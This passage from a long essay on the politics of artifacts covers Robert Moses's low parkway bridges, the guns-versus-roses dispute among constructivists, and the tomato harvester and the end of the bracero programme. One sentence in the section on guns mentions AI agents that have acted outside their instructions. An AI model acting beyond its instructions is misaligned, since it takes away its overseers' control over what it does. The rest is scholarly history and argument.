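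Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist", meaning that Moses shared the prejudices of the East Coast establishment and carried out policies that left divisions of race and class unchanged. He also quotes a remark, which Shapiro attributed to Moses's old friend Frances Perkins, that Moses loved the public "but not as people". Joerges denies only that Moses pursued openly racist schemes, but if Caro is right about the permits, that denial is too generous to Moses.

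### Measuring the bridges

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted the story, although he thought Moses was plainly a bigot. In 2017 he tested it by comparing the clearances of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period. Moses's engineers had copied their designs from earlier parkways in Westchester County, north of the city, whose bridges were also low. If the Southern State bridges were no lower than the Westchester ones, Shapiro's story would look doubtful.

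The Southern State's bridges turned out to be substantially lower. According to NYC Urbanism's summary, eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four bridges had less than eight feet of clearance. Campanella wrote, "It appears that Sid Shapiro was right."

Campanella's figures contradict Joerges's statement that Moses did nothing different from any other parks commissioner in the country. They also make it more likely that Shapiro correctly remembered an instruction about height, but they cannot show the reason for it. Campanella agrees with Joerges that early parkways banned buses for the sake of the scenery, not because of race.

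According to Route Fifty's *New York State ‘Bridge Strikes’ Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015), stone arch bridges over parkways in the lower Hudson Valley, which includes Westchester, tend to have clearances of eight to eleven feet. A twelve-foot bus cannot pass under any bridge in that range, so lowering one from ten feet to nine would not keep out any more twelve-foot buses. The difference Campanella found matters only for lower buses, so we need to know how tall the buses of the 1920s were before we can say that the extra reduction served to exclude them.

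The landscape may also explain part of the gap. Several Westchester parkways follow river valleys, where a crossing road may already be well above the parkway. Southern Long Island is flat, so every extra foot of clearance meant digging out the parkway or building up the road across it. That would fit Vollmer's recollection about cost. Resurfacing since the 1920s has probably changed some clearances, though it would have affected all the parkways. To separate cost from intention, a historian would have to find the original drawings and estimates, or at least compare bridges on similar ground.

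The disagreement became public again in November 2021, when Pete Buttigieg, then the American transportation secretary, mentioned an underpass too low for a bus carrying Black and Puerto Rican children to a beach. *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News, Along With a Debate* (Brasuell, 2021) describes how Republican politicians mocked Buttigieg and several journalists defended him. The *Post*'s fact checker, Glenn Kessler, found reputable scholars on both sides and advised him to keep to claims that historians cannot challenge. Racist highway building is not in doubt, since officials in many American cities built roads through Black neighbourhoods. The claim about Moses's purpose is plausible, but it rests on one man's memory.

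### Who decides what a bridge does?

Eight years before Joerges, Steve Woolgar had attacked the story without looking into Moses. In *The Turn to Technology in Social Studies of Science* (1991), which Joerges quotes, he complains that Winner's stories depend on a definitive account of what a technology does. Scholars generally agree that it is hard to separate the effects of a technology from those of its social surroundings. Yet Winner simply names racial exclusion as the effect of the bridges, which breaks Woolgar's rule that analysts should not declare one reading correct.

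In his 1993 article on the black box, Winner answered that some readings of the bridges have better support than others. According to Joerges, Winner also finds arguments like Woolgar's frivolous at a time when technological systems are becoming more dangerous.

Woolgar was right to be suspicious, because Winner moves in a few lines from the claim that the bridges blocked tall buses to the claim that they kept Black New Yorkers from the beach. The second claim depends on fares, permits, travel times and who owned a car. But Woolgar did not examine any other version of the story. Joerges, Jackson and Campanella later did, and they argued about bans, budgets and bridge measurements to try to find out which version was true. They were following Winner's principle that evidence can favour one reading over another, even though the evidence counted partly against his own example.

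The physical claim is much harder to dispute. NYC Urbanism describes a recent crash in which a bus full of high-school students hit a low bridge on the Southern State. The bridge was too low for the bus, even though the driver presumably thought the way was clear.

Latour used the bridges for a different purpose in a 1988 article on the door closer, published under the name Jim Johnson. He says that door closers that need a firm push discriminate against very small and very old people. They are also a nuisance to anyone carrying packages, who in his view is usually a fairly low-paid employee. He credits Winner with the idea that objects can discriminate, but with some mockery, since a millionaire with his arms full would have the same trouble. As Joerges explains, Latour thinks that an object gets its power from its connections with other things and people, so different connections can undo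 that power.

On this view, the Long Island bridge excludes people only in combination with tall buses, a rule about commercial traffic, a missing railway branch and passengers who cannot afford a car. If one of these changes, the bridge may exclude hardly anyone. Davis pointed out that by the 1920s, when Moses began building, some working-class families could afford cheap or second-hand cars, which could pass under the bridges.

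Latour's account fits the history better than Winner's or Woolgar's because it includes the height of the bridges without treating it as the whole explanation. But it doesn't identify which part of the combination matters most or which would be hardest to change. Raising two hundred bridges, for example, would take far longer than cutting a fare, which a parks commission can do in an afternoon.

### A story that keeps changing

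Joerges also studied how the story spread. By 1998 he could find 151 journal citations of Winner's essay, and he compares its spread to Chinese whispers, the children's game in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next. One of his former student assistants had published a version with four details that are not in Winner's essay: Moses was an architect, the bridges dated from the 1930s, the parkways were the only roads to the beach, and Winner had discovered the low clearances himself. Scholars had also used the story for opposite purposes. MacKenzie and Wajcman, for instance, used it to argue against technological determinism.

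Woolgar and his colleague Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue with *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?*. They said that people at Brunel University had been passing around evidence in Moses's favour since at least November 1992, but they warned readers against concluding that Joerges had proved Winner wrong, because this would suggest that scholars were close to establishing what Moses really intended. They called the story an urban legend, "essentially inconcludeable", which would keep changing whatever anyone discovered. They also suggested that Winner had used the story to block interpretivist arguments like theirs.

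Joerges (1999) replies in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that an urban legend has no known author and almost never a traceable document behind it, whereas this story has both. He prefers to call it a parable, a tale that scholars use to teach a lesson. He also denies that Moses's intentions play any significant part in his argument. His complaint was that teachers should handle such parables with care, and that Winner's claims are doubtful for *any* artifact. He says he deliberately chose historians sympathetic to Moses, and that he expanded his account of the facts only because a reviewer wanted more proof. People who cite him as having refuted Caro therefore credit him with something he says he did not attempt.

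A historian can check whether Joerges's arguments about bans and alternative routes are sound, whatever he meant to do with them. Woolgar and Cooper's position is harder to defend. We may never know what Moses had in mind in 1925 because the evidence is missing, but that does not make the height of the bridges or the rule about buses equally unknowable.

They were better at predicting what would happen to the story. Joerges expected people to cite it less often. Yet *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) repeats it as established fact, to warn that people might exploit the biases of image generators for political ends. City Observatory's *The Week Observed, January 26, 2024* (2024) wrongly placed the low overpasses on the Long Island Expressway, a wide modern highway that Moses later built alongside the parkways.

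### Exclusion that nobody intended

If Shapiro was wrong and Moses kept the bridges low purely to save money, Winner would lose his strongest example of a deliberate political design. His wider argument does not depend on that example, because he never claimed that artifacts have political consequences only when somebody plans them. In the same essay he writes that the most important examples go beyond the categories of intended and unintended. His examples include a harvesting machine that put farmers out of business, though nobody had plotted against them, and the buildings and buses that excluded disabled people.

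A flight of steps at the entrance to a town hall is a useful comparison with the bridges. On Long Island a rule also kept buses off the parkways, so it is difficult to say how much the bridges contributed. The steps keep a wheelchair user out without any rule, even if she has every right to attend the meeting and the clerk is eager to see her. If the town builds a ramp, she can go in, although neither her legal position nor anybody's opinion of her has changed.

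Joerges's theory has trouble explaining how buildings exclude wheelchair users. He argues that a building's power comes from authorisation, the accepted rules about who owns a place and who may use it, rather than from its form. He says that these limits depend on the building's form "only rarely and in the most trivial senses". Rules do explain a great deal, including why most people stay out of offices they could easily walk into. But a wheelchair user may be authorised to enter a building and still be unable to get in because it has no ramp. That barrier is not trivial to her, and such barriers were common enough that disabled Americans built a national movement around them.

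That movement could also name the object it wanted changed. In July 1978, nineteen disabled activists in Denver surrounded two city buses and kept them there overnight because the buses had steps and no lifts. They wanted equipment that would get a wheelchair on board, rather than a change in the transit company's attitude toward them.

A follower of Latour could reply that the step excludes people only when they use a wheelchair and there is no lift. This is true, and disability activists have long made a similar point. Under their social model of disability, an impairment becomes a disability in surroundings designed for other bodies. But those surroundings still include a step of a certain height. Calling the exclusion relational means that the step matters to some people and not to others, and the word "affordance" is relational in the same sense.

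Intention does matter when we assign blame, and it sometimes determines whether a court can help. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court of the United States held that a government measure does not violate the constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose. A Black bus passenger who brought a constitutional case over the parkway bridges would therefore have needed to prove that Moses intended to discriminate, with Shapiro as the main witness. Nine years later, in *Alexander v. Choate*, the court considered a federal law against disability discrimination. It observed that Congress meant the law to address architectural barriers, although nobody had built them to exclude disabled people. A law that covered only deliberate barriers would have missed most of what kept disabled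 people out.

Winner's bridge example has probably drawn too much attention to motive. If a planner thinks discrimination looks like Robert Moses giving a secret order, she may not look for it in her own routine decisions about bus stops. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* similarly argues that treating Moses as a bogeyman keeps planners from understanding racism. Joerges accuses Winner of making Moses a scapegoat for a whole culture of planning. Winner told Joerges in conversation that his point was "not explanatory, it is about political choices". That is a reasonable aim, but people making such choices need to know whether the bridge, the permit office or the fare kept families from the beach.

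### What a low bridge adds to a ban

Joerges's point about the parkway rule still weakens Winner's account of the bridges' early effects. While the rule banned buses from the parkways, the bridges probably made very little difference to who reached Jones Beach. A company running buses to a timetable could not have broken the rule every day unnoticed. Even if Moses had built every bridge fourteen feet high, the rule would have kept regular buses off the parkways, and passengers would have taken the same slow roads.

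The bridges do stop vehicles that ignore the ban or whose drivers don't know about it. According to a New York State Senate statement that cites the state's transportation department, there have been about 200 bridge strikes a year since 2005, mostly by trucks that should not have been on a parkway. The bridges stop trucks that a police officer might have missed, but the collisions damage the trucks and delay the traffic behind them.

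A larger difference would appear if the legislature repealed the ban. Shapiro apparently thought so too. In an interview relayed by a blog post, *Friday, December 2, 2022*, Caro recalls him saying that Moses's people got a law passed banning buses from the parkways because Moses did not want poor people, particularly poor people of colour, at Jones Beach. Shapiro then remarked that a law can always be changed, but a bridge is very hard to tear down once it is up. Caro was remembering a conversation from decades earlier, and the account of the ban conflicts with Davis's evidence that such bans were ordinary practice. Still, the remark explains why someone who already had a ban might also want low bridges. Even Joerges, in a footnote on Shapiro's testimony, wonders whether Moses enjoyed the thought that his bridges might block public transport for decades after his death.

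The reasoning is sound whether or not Moses followed it. Bus operators argued for access to the road to Mount Vernon, won, and ran their buses. Operators on Long Island could have won the same argument and still been unable to run full-size buses on the Southern State until somebody paid to rebuild its bridges. Every low bridge on a through route would have had to be rebuilt, since even one would block it.

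The official reason for the ban has changed. Parkways originally excluded commercial vehicles to protect a quiet drive through a park, and engineers could build low bridges because no tall vehicle was supposed to pass under them. By the 1960s, as Joerges notes, Moses's Long Island parkways had become some of the busiest and most congested highways in the world, so little quiet was left to protect. Officials now cite the low bridges as the reason for the ban. A speaker at the New York State Senate's *Public Hearing* (2012) explained that trucks may not use the parkways because the overpasses are too low for them. A safety leaflet from CDTC, a transportation planning body for the Albany area, gives the same reason for excluding buses and mentions clearances as low as 6 feet 11 inches.

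This is more awkward for Joerges's argument than anything in Caro. He holds that a structure gets its power from the rules about who may use a place. Here the old rule helped produce the low bridges, which are now the reason for the rule. A historian could explain why Moses's generation banned buses without mentioning the bridges' height, but not why the state still bans them.

The bridges don't make the situation permanent. Engineers can raise a bridge or lower the road beneath it, and a low minibus could use much of the parkway now if the law allowed it. Buses can also take the Expressway, and a seasonal public service runs to Jones Beach. But even after the law changes, rebuilding can take decades, as it has on New York's subway. In 1990 Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which gave disabled people broad rights to use public transport. In 2022, when most stations still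 had no step-free route, the city's transit authority agreed to make nearly all of them accessible by 2055.

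## Guns: does an artifact have effects apart from how people interpret it?

Constructivists had an easy reply to Winner about the Long Island bridges, because whether the bridges kept anyone from the beach depended on buses, fares and permits. A gun is a harder case. A bullet seems to injure people whatever they think about guns, so if constructivists can show that even this effect depends on interpretation, they can probably show it for any artifact. Three scholars debated this in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 1991 and 1992, shortly before Winner published his attack on constructivism in the same journal.

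### Roses and bullets

The argument began with computers. Rob Kling, who studied computing in organisations at the University of California, Irvine, published *Computerization and social transformations* in 1991. He was sceptical of magazine writers who announced a computer "revolution", because researchers who looked carefully often had trouble finding large social changes. In case studies from welfare agencies, urban planning, accounting, marketing and manufacturing, he found that computers restructured some relationships and reinforced others. Much depended on how people used a system, not only on how it was produced or sold.

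Kling treated what a computer can do as part of the explanation, though his account was not technological determinism. Steve Woolgar and Keith Grint objected that he was taking those capabilities for granted. In the exchange that followed, Kling said that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with a dozen roses than with bullets.

Grint and Woolgar replied in *Computers, Guns and Roses: What's Social about Being Shot?* (1992) that social description determines what counts as being shot, injured or killed. An analyst who strips away layers of description will therefore never reach a purely technical effect underneath.

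This is more plausible than it sounds. A police officer whose vest stops a bullet will probably say that someone shot her, but a hospital that counts gunshot wounds would leave her out.

Injury also depends on how people describe it. During the First World War, the British Army divided soldiers who broke down under shellfire into "Shell-shock W", for wounded, and "Shell-shock S", for sick. Only the men marked W could wear a wound stripe. Two soldiers with the same tremor might therefore go home with different standing because an officer had decided that an enemy explosion caused only one of the tremors.

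Even whether someone is dead can depend on how death is defined. In 1973 Andrew Lyons shot Samuel Moore in the head in Oakland, California. Doctors found that Moore's brain had stopped working, but a machine kept him breathing and his heart was still beating when surgeons removed it for a transplant. Lyons's lawyer argued that the surgeons had killed Moore. The judge told the jury that Moore had died when his brain did, and the jury convicted Lyons of manslaughter.

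So Grint and Woolgar are right that descriptions of this kind are social and may have serious consequences, including a prison sentence. The judge's ruling decided when Moore legally died and who was responsible. If the judge had defined death by the heartbeat instead, Lyons might have escaped the conviction, but the bullet would have done the same damage to Moore's brain.

Joerges remarks drily that Grint and Woolgar demonstrated the usefulness of roses as deadly weapons. A rose could lead to a platoon's death if an officer sent it as the agreed signal for an ambush. But somebody would have to recognise the signal and open fire, whereas a bullet can kill soldiers who don't recognise it.

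Kling's rejoinder gives his answer in its title, *When Gunfire Shatters Bone: Reducing Sociotechnical Systems to Social Relationships* (1992). The example is well chosen, because a bone can break without an inquest or a legal definition. The subtitle names what he considered the mistake. An army's firepower comes from weapons and ammunition as well as from training and orders, and a sociologist who mentions only the relationships between people cannot explain why armies buy rifles rather than flowers.

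### What people know and what happens to them

The claim that interpretation settles what a gun does can mean two things. It can mean that people learn of an effect only by interpreting evidence, which is true of nearly everything. Or it can mean that the effect itself depends on interpretation, so that a different interpretation would have produced a different effect. The second meaning holds for the rose in the ambush, and Grint and Woolgar need it to hold for the bullet as well. They cannot establish this just by showing that every report of a gunshot wound involves interpretation, since doctors also interpret X-rays to find broken bones, and the bones are broken however the X-rays are read.

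Brey separates two versions of the constructivist argument. In one, users run into a physical limit because they have learned to interpret the artifact as imposing it, and the limit would disappear if they interpreted the artifact differently. This does happen, and Brey gives the example of a very large person who wrongly believes she cannot get through a doorway.

It is less plausible for bullets, as a 1905 uprising against German rule in the south of German East Africa, now mainland Tanzania, showed. A spirit medium called Kinjikitile Ngwale had handed out a medicine that was supposed to turn German bullets into water, *maji* in Swahili. On 30 August several thousand fighters attacked the German post at Mahenge, where a small garrison with two machine guns killed large numbers of them. Some rebels reportedly explained such deaths by saying that the dead had broken the rules that came with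 the medicine. There was interpretive flexibility about why the medicine had failed, but it did not protect other fighters from the bullets.

The machine guns also affected who had power by letting a few soldiers hold off thousands. But they don't fully explain the German victory. Most of the people who died in the war starved after German forces destroyed crops and food stores.

In Brey's other version, the one-worker kitchen was just another interpretation. On this view, there may well be physical limits, but nobody, including the analyst, can reliably identify them.

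The death of President James Garfield is a useful test of whether an artifact has effects apart from how people interpret it. Charles Guiteau shot him in the back in July 1881. The doctors in charge concluded that the bullet had lodged on the right side of his body, and repeatedly probed the wound with unsterilised fingers and instruments. Garfield died in September, and doctors at the autopsy found the bullet on the left.

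The doctors' interpretation had serious effects, because their probing probably helped to infect Garfield. Guiteau exploited this, saying that the doctors had killed Garfield and he had only shot him. But the doctors' belief that the bullet was on the right-hand side did not change where it was.

A constructivist may reply that the autopsy report is also an interpretation, and that a historian who relies on it is merely accepting the most recent one. The historian does rely on the report as evidence, but the bullet had come to rest in July and the pathologists examined the body in September, so their agreement cannot have determined where it was. A researcher may decline, as a rule of method, to say where the bullet was, but that is no reason to think its position depended on what people said about it.

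Constructivists can give a better answer by accepting that the bone is broken and asking what the break explains. Courts, newspapers and governments respond to an injury as it is described to them, and people with power often choose the description. For years, American medical examiners attributed some deaths in police custody to "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation that could kill by itself. The diagnosis drew attention away from the officers who had restrained the person or used an electric stun weapon. The American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed the idea in 2009 and withdrew its endorsement in 2023. A history of those deaths that covered only voltages and blocked airways would leave out how officials avoided blame.

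This is a good reason to study descriptions, and Winner could accept it, but the physical effects don't depend on how people describe them. Critics of the diagnosis argued that it was wrong about why people had died, and they pointed to what officers had done to the bodies of those who died. If the cause of death were whatever the medical examiner wrote on the certificate, the critics could have called the diagnosis unkind or politically convenient, but not mistaken.

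### Affordances as a middle position

In *Technologies, Texts and Affordances* (2001), the sociologist Ian Hutchby tried to find a position between determinism and constructivism. He mainly criticised a 1997 book by Grint and Woolgar that relies on Woolgar's comparison of machines to texts. Hutchby wanted sociologists to study how technology shapes social life as well as the reverse, and to recognise that material objects both enable and constrain what people do.

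He took the word "affordance" from the American psychologist James Gibson, who invented it to describe what an environment offers an animal. A person can grasp an object, for instance, only if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand. This depends on both the object and the hand, so a ball that an adult can pick up in one hand may be too big for a child.

Hutchby argued that an object's affordances limit how people can interpret it but do not determine a single interpretation. A rifle can serve as a threat, an heirloom, a club or evidence in a trial, but not as a blanket.

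His dispute with Grint and Woolgar is easiest to follow in an example from their own research, retold in *When is an Affordance?* (Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis, 2009). A computer company was testing a new educational machine on people who had never used it. One of them, Ruth, had to connect a printer. She read the manual, looked at the back of the computer, and could not see where the plug went. "I must be extremely thick," she said, and asked one of the observers for help. The observers then discovered that the lead they had given her was for an earlier model and would not fit.

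Grint and Woolgar treat this as a story about identity and authority, in which the company's staff were insiders who could speak for the machine and Ruth was an outsider trying to reconcile the manual with what she saw. Hutchby replies that they have missed the obvious point, which is that Ruth failed because the plug's shape didn't match the socket's.

Bloomfield and colleagues think Hutchby's explanation is necessary but incomplete. The mismatch explains why the plug would not go in, but not why Ruth blamed herself. She did so because people who supposedly knew better had assured her the task was possible. She was also following their rules, and doesn't seem to have been free to look for another lead.

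They contrast her with the crew of Apollo 13, the American moon mission that had to turn back in 1970. The three astronauts abandoned their damaged command module and sheltered in the lunar module, whose air filters would wear out long before the crew reached home. The command module had more filters, but they were square and the lunar module's sockets were round. Engineers on the ground gathered the same kinds of objects the astronauts had on board and built an adaptor from suit hoses, plastic bags, the cardboard covers of manuals and duct tape. They radioed instructions to the crew, who built a working copy.

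Bloomfield and colleagues use the contrast to show that what an object affords depends on the other people and objects around it. They are right, but the contrast also supports Hutchby. The engineers used a manual's cover to carry air, which no designer had intended. The cover could do this because it was stiff and airtight. Netting would not have worked, whatever the engineers called it. The square filter also did not fit the round socket, so they had to build something to connect the two.

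The same authors object to Hutchby saying that an artifact "possesses" affordances. A fire is good for cooking only while somebody controls it, and a postbox is good for posting letters only where there is a postal service. They also mention Leon Sampson, an Australian strongman who ate a car in 1970 for a prize of 20,000 Australian dollars, though most people would say that a car does not afford eating. In their own research on housebound disabled people in north-west England who had received reconditioned computers, the usefulness of the machine depended on people's bodies and on what else was available to them.

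These are fair warnings against lists of affordances that ignore the user, but they don't show that interpretation determines an artifact's effects. Sampson presumably had to cut his car into very small pieces before he could eat it, and the reason has nothing to do with culture.

Brian Rappert criticised Hutchby on related grounds in *Technologies, Texts and Possibilities* (2003). Bloomfield and colleagues cite him to support their view that sociologists should investigate affordances rather than treat them as final explanations. Rappert had studied so-called non-lethal weapons such as incapacitating sprays. Manufacturers, police forces and campaigners disagree about what these weapons do to people, so a sociologist who says that a spray affords safe restraint is taking a side in the dispute she is studying.

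Hutchby (2003), in *Affordances and the analysis of technologically mediated interaction*, defended the concept of affordances as a tool for studying how people interact through technologies such as the telephone. On an ordinary landline, the person who answers cannot see who is calling, so the two speakers have to establish who they are. Americans have usually said hello and relied on recognising the voice, while the Dutch have usually answered with their names. The telephone creates the same problem for both groups but allows different solutions. Researchers can hear this in recordings without imposing a theory of telephones on the speakers.

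This answer works well for telephones but less well for sprays, because a sociologist can't learn from a recording of an arrest what a chemical did to someone's lungs. She has to depend on toxicologists, who may disagree with each other or work for the manufacturer. Rappert is right that she should be careful about whom she believes. But she is then choosing between better and worse evidence about an effect, and that would be strange if there were no effect apart from the competing accounts.

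### What it can mean to say that a gun acts

According to Brey, when realists say that an artifact *acts*, they mean that its design can bring about social change in a way that cannot be reduced to the actions of the people who made it or use it. The more careful realists, whom he calls contextual realists, accept that the same artifact will have different effects in different settings. They still attribute the effects to the artifact when it is the main thing that varies.

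Whether a gun explains an outcome depends on the comparison. Kling compares soldiers under fire with soldiers who receive roses, and there the weapon makes the difference. If we compare two countries with equally many guns and very different murder rates, the guns cannot explain the difference, and we have to look at factors such as laws, policing or poverty. Americans who say guns kill people and those who say people kill people are often making different comparisons, and both can be right about their own.

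Brey thinks realists underestimate how often artifacts affect people through shared ideas. He gives the example of the hard, plain bench on which servants and tradesmen had to wait in the hallways of Victorian houses, while the owner's social equals walked straight in. The bench was physically hard, but it marked people as inferior because Victorians associated plain furniture with the lower classes.

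His own position, *differentiated constructivism*, is that some of an artifact's effects are physical, others come from how people see it, and many are a mixture that an analyst can usually separate. He also distinguishes physical constraints by strength. A heavy weight on a hotel key encourages guests to leave it at the desk, but they can still take it with them. American cars briefly had a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts, and drivers could get round it only by tampering with the car.

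Guns have both physical effects and effects that depend on belief. A robber with a convincing replica can make a cashier hand over the money only because she believes the gun is real, and the replica can't shoot her if she refuses. Most of the power people get from real guns also depends on belief, since armed guards and soldiers threaten far more often than they fire. But the threat is credible because everyone knows what a loaded gun can do. A constructivist who studied only the belief could describe the robbery well but would have trouble explaining why people fear guns.

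The social theorist Dave Elder-Vass argues in *Material Parts in Social Structures* that a group of people and their equipment can form one "socio-technical entity", with powers that come from both. The garrison at Mahenge fits this description, because neither the soldiers nor the machine guns could have stopped the attack alone.

None of these ways of acting requires an intention, which is one reason to be careful when people apply the word to AI agents that have acted outside their instructions. An artifact can also help cause a death without being to blame for it. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, his rifle is part of the explanation, but only he and the people who armed or commanded him can be guilty.

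## The tomato harvester: power shifted without anyone planning it

Winner's main example of an artifact that shifted power without anyone intending it is a machine that picks tomatoes. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s to harvest the tomatoes that canneries turn into ketchup, paste and sauce. In Winner's account, very large growers gained from it at the expense of small growers and farm workers.

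### A machine and a tomato to suit it

Crews picking by hand went through a field three or four times, boxing the ripe tomatoes and leaving the green ones for later. The harvester goes down each row once, cuts the plants off at the ground and shakes the fruit loose. At first, at least eight workers rode along to remove debris, according to *Mechanizing the Tomato Harvest*, a history of the machine by The Henry Ford museum. By the time Winner was writing, the newest models sorted the fruit electronically and loaded it into containers that held up to 25 tons.

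Ordinary tomatoes ripen over several weeks and bruise easily, so they would not have suited the machine. In the 1940s and 1950s breeders crossed varieties to get thick-skinned tomatoes of uniform size that ripened together. Winner adds that these tomatoes were less tasty. Ildi Carlisle-Cummins, who has retold the story for the university's Davis campus, suggests that this mattered less because they went into foods with plenty of sugar and salt.

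Pinch and Bijker could have described this part of the history. Engineers and breeders adapted the machine and the plant to each other, and the result had to be acceptable to the canning companies, which bought nearly all of these tomatoes. Nothing suggests that anyone consulted the pickers.

### Winner's figures

According to Winner, the harvester sold for more than $50,000 and cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, but tomato production rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

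Winner took his figure for the savings from a 1970 article by the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler. He does not mention their estimate that society had gained enough from the harvester to compensate displaced workers for their lost wages and still come out well ahead. That estimate strengthens the case for the machine, but it also makes the treatment of the workers harder to excuse, because there was enough money to compensate them.

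The numbers of growers and jobs come from Friedland and Barton's *Tomato technology* (1976). Later accounts agree that most growers gave up tomatoes but differ on the details. *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that plaintiffs suing the university said the machine cost $175,000 and had put 3,500 growers out of business and 18,000 farm workers out of jobs. Carlisle-Cummins writes that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years, which she calls 82 per cent, though it is 89.

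Inflation and electronic sorters probably explain much of the difference in price. The claim that growers went "out of business" is stronger than Winner's, since a farmer who stops growing tomatoes can plant something else. The gap between 18,000 and 32,000 jobs is more troubling. Seasonal jobs are hard to count because someone who picks for six weeks is a tomato worker in September but not in March. Winner also does not say how his figure was calculated.

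### What happened when the braceros left

Winner calls the lost jobs "a direct consequence of mechanization", but he never mentions the Bracero programme in his account of the harvester. From 1942 to 1964, this series of agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican workers for a season at a time. More of them worked in California's tomato fields than anywhere else.

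The agricultural economist Philip Martin estimates that about 45,000 people picked California's processing tomatoes at the peak of the 1960 season, and that some 80 per cent of them were braceros. If he is right, most of those pickers would have lost their jobs when the bracero programme ended even if nobody had invented a harvester. Winner could have learned of the connection from researchers he cites, because Friedland and Barton's *Destalking the Wily Tomato* (1975) had already attributed the change in how Californians grew, harvested and processed tomatoes to the end of the programme.

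The Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964, mainly to improve wages and employment for American farm workers. Almost half a million Mexican workers lost access to American farms. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used this as a natural experiment, because some states had relied heavily on these workers and others had never used them.

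The three economists searched government archives to find out how many braceros each state had employed. They measured a state's exposure as the average Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955, well before the programme ended. They then compared 46 states with a regression that, for wages, amounts to this:

wage = state effect + quarter effect + γ × (Mexican share in 1955, counted only from 1965 onwards)

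The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as the amount of farmland, and the quarter effect removes anything that moved wages across the whole country. The remaining term, γ, measures how much more wages changed in states that lost more braceros. This is the effect of the policy only if wages in these states would have followed similar trends without it.

According to economic theory, if farmers could not adjust at all, wages should have risen by about 12 per cent in a state where braceros had made up 30 per cent of the seasonal workforce. If farmers could buy more equipment but could not change their methods or crops, the rise should have been about 3 per cent. The estimated effect on hourly wages was slightly negative, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and clearly incompatible with both predictions. Employment of American seasonal workers did not detectably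 rise either.

Clemens and colleagues think many farmers replaced the braceros with machines instead of competing for local workers. Tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but few growers used them in the first several years. California growers adopted them rapidly as soon as the braceros left. Science for the People, a magazine founded by radical scientists, says the share of the state's tomatoes harvested by machine rose from 1 to 95 per cent in six years, whereas cotton took 30. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, which had employed no more than a few dozen braceros.

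Farmers who grew asparagus, lettuce or celery had no comparable machine. In states that had depended on braceros, production of these crops fell relative to other states and stayed down for years.

Clemens and colleagues used votes in Congress to test whether growers let the programme die because they already had a usable harvester. They found that representatives of the states that used the most braceros supported the programme to the end.

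Science for the People attributes the speed of the change partly to the United Farm Workers, the union led by Cesar Chavez, whose demands for better pay encouraged growers to buy machines. Those demands may have kept the change going, but they probably didn't start it, because growers were already turning to the harvester when the grape strike that made the union famous began in September 1965.

The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which campaigns for lower immigration, gives the more familiar explanation that farm wages rose after 1964 and growers mechanised in response. Wages did rise, but Clemens and colleagues found that they rose faster in states that had never had braceros. This disagreement matters little for the history of the harvester, since both explanations begin with the end of the bracero programme.

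The evidence on tomatoes is thinner than the evidence on wages, because yearly figures for mechanisation exist only for California and Ohio, which differ in many ways besides their use of braceros. Still, the timing in California strongly favours a social explanation of why the harvester spread. The machine had been available for years before Congress and two presidents changed who could pick tomatoes, which gave growers a new reason to want it. The politicians had hoped to help American farm workers, but they hastened the spread of a machine that did some of those workers' work.

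### Why so few growers remained

The end of the Bracero programme explains why growers wanted harvesters, but not why about 3,400 of them stopped growing tomatoes. To explain that, we need to look at the machine's price and how much it could pick.

Suppose a grower paid $50,000 for a harvester and used it for five seasons. Ignoring interest and repairs, it would cost $10,000 a season, or $20 a ton for someone who grew 500 tons a year and $2 a ton for someone who grew 5,000. Even if small and large growers had seen the machine in the same way, it would still have been a bad purchase for the small grower and a good one for the large grower.

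American farming was becoming more concentrated anyway. The number of farms fell by about a quarter between the agricultural censuses of 1959 and 1969. But by Winner's figures, the number of California tomato growers fell by 85 per cent in roughly a decade, so the general trend explains only part of the change.

Winner says the harvester's size and cost made it compatible "only" with highly concentrated growing, which is too strong. Many wheat farmers on the Great Plains hire travelling crews with combine harvesters instead of buying their own. Small tomato growers could also have hired or shared a machine, if banks would lend to them, canneries would take their fruit on a suitable schedule and their fields did not all ripen in the same week. These conditions are mostly social, and a constructivist could study them. But they mattered because the machine was too expensive for one small farm,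 so even this explanation has to include the machine's price and capabilities.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without the harvester. In one account that Carlisle-Cummins reports, it saved an industry that would almost certainly have moved to Mexico. The fall in asparagus and lettuce production makes some decline in tomato production plausible, and growers and cannery workers would then have lost their livelihoods too. Food companies also gained from the machine. De la Peña (2013) describes how plentiful tomatoes let them make cheap sauces and pastes, which helped the convenience-food industry grow.

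Winner's argument is stronger for the electronic sorter than for the original harvester, because the harm came more clearly from the machine itself. The sorter replaced people who rode on the harvesters, and it arrived long after the last braceros had gone home, so the end of the bracero programme was not the immediate reason these workers lost their jobs. Winner treats the sorter as a separate design decision that again changed the balance of wealth and power.

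### The lawsuit against the university

Friedland and Barton cleared the harvester's developers, and the breeders of the hard tomato, of wanting to concentrate the industry. Winner accepts this but compares it to a card game in which someone stacked the deck long ago. He argues that agricultural research at public universities had tended to favour large agribusiness companies for many decades. The law also disadvantaged farm workers, who, according to The Henry Ford, did not get the protections that New Deal legislation gave other workers in the 1930s.

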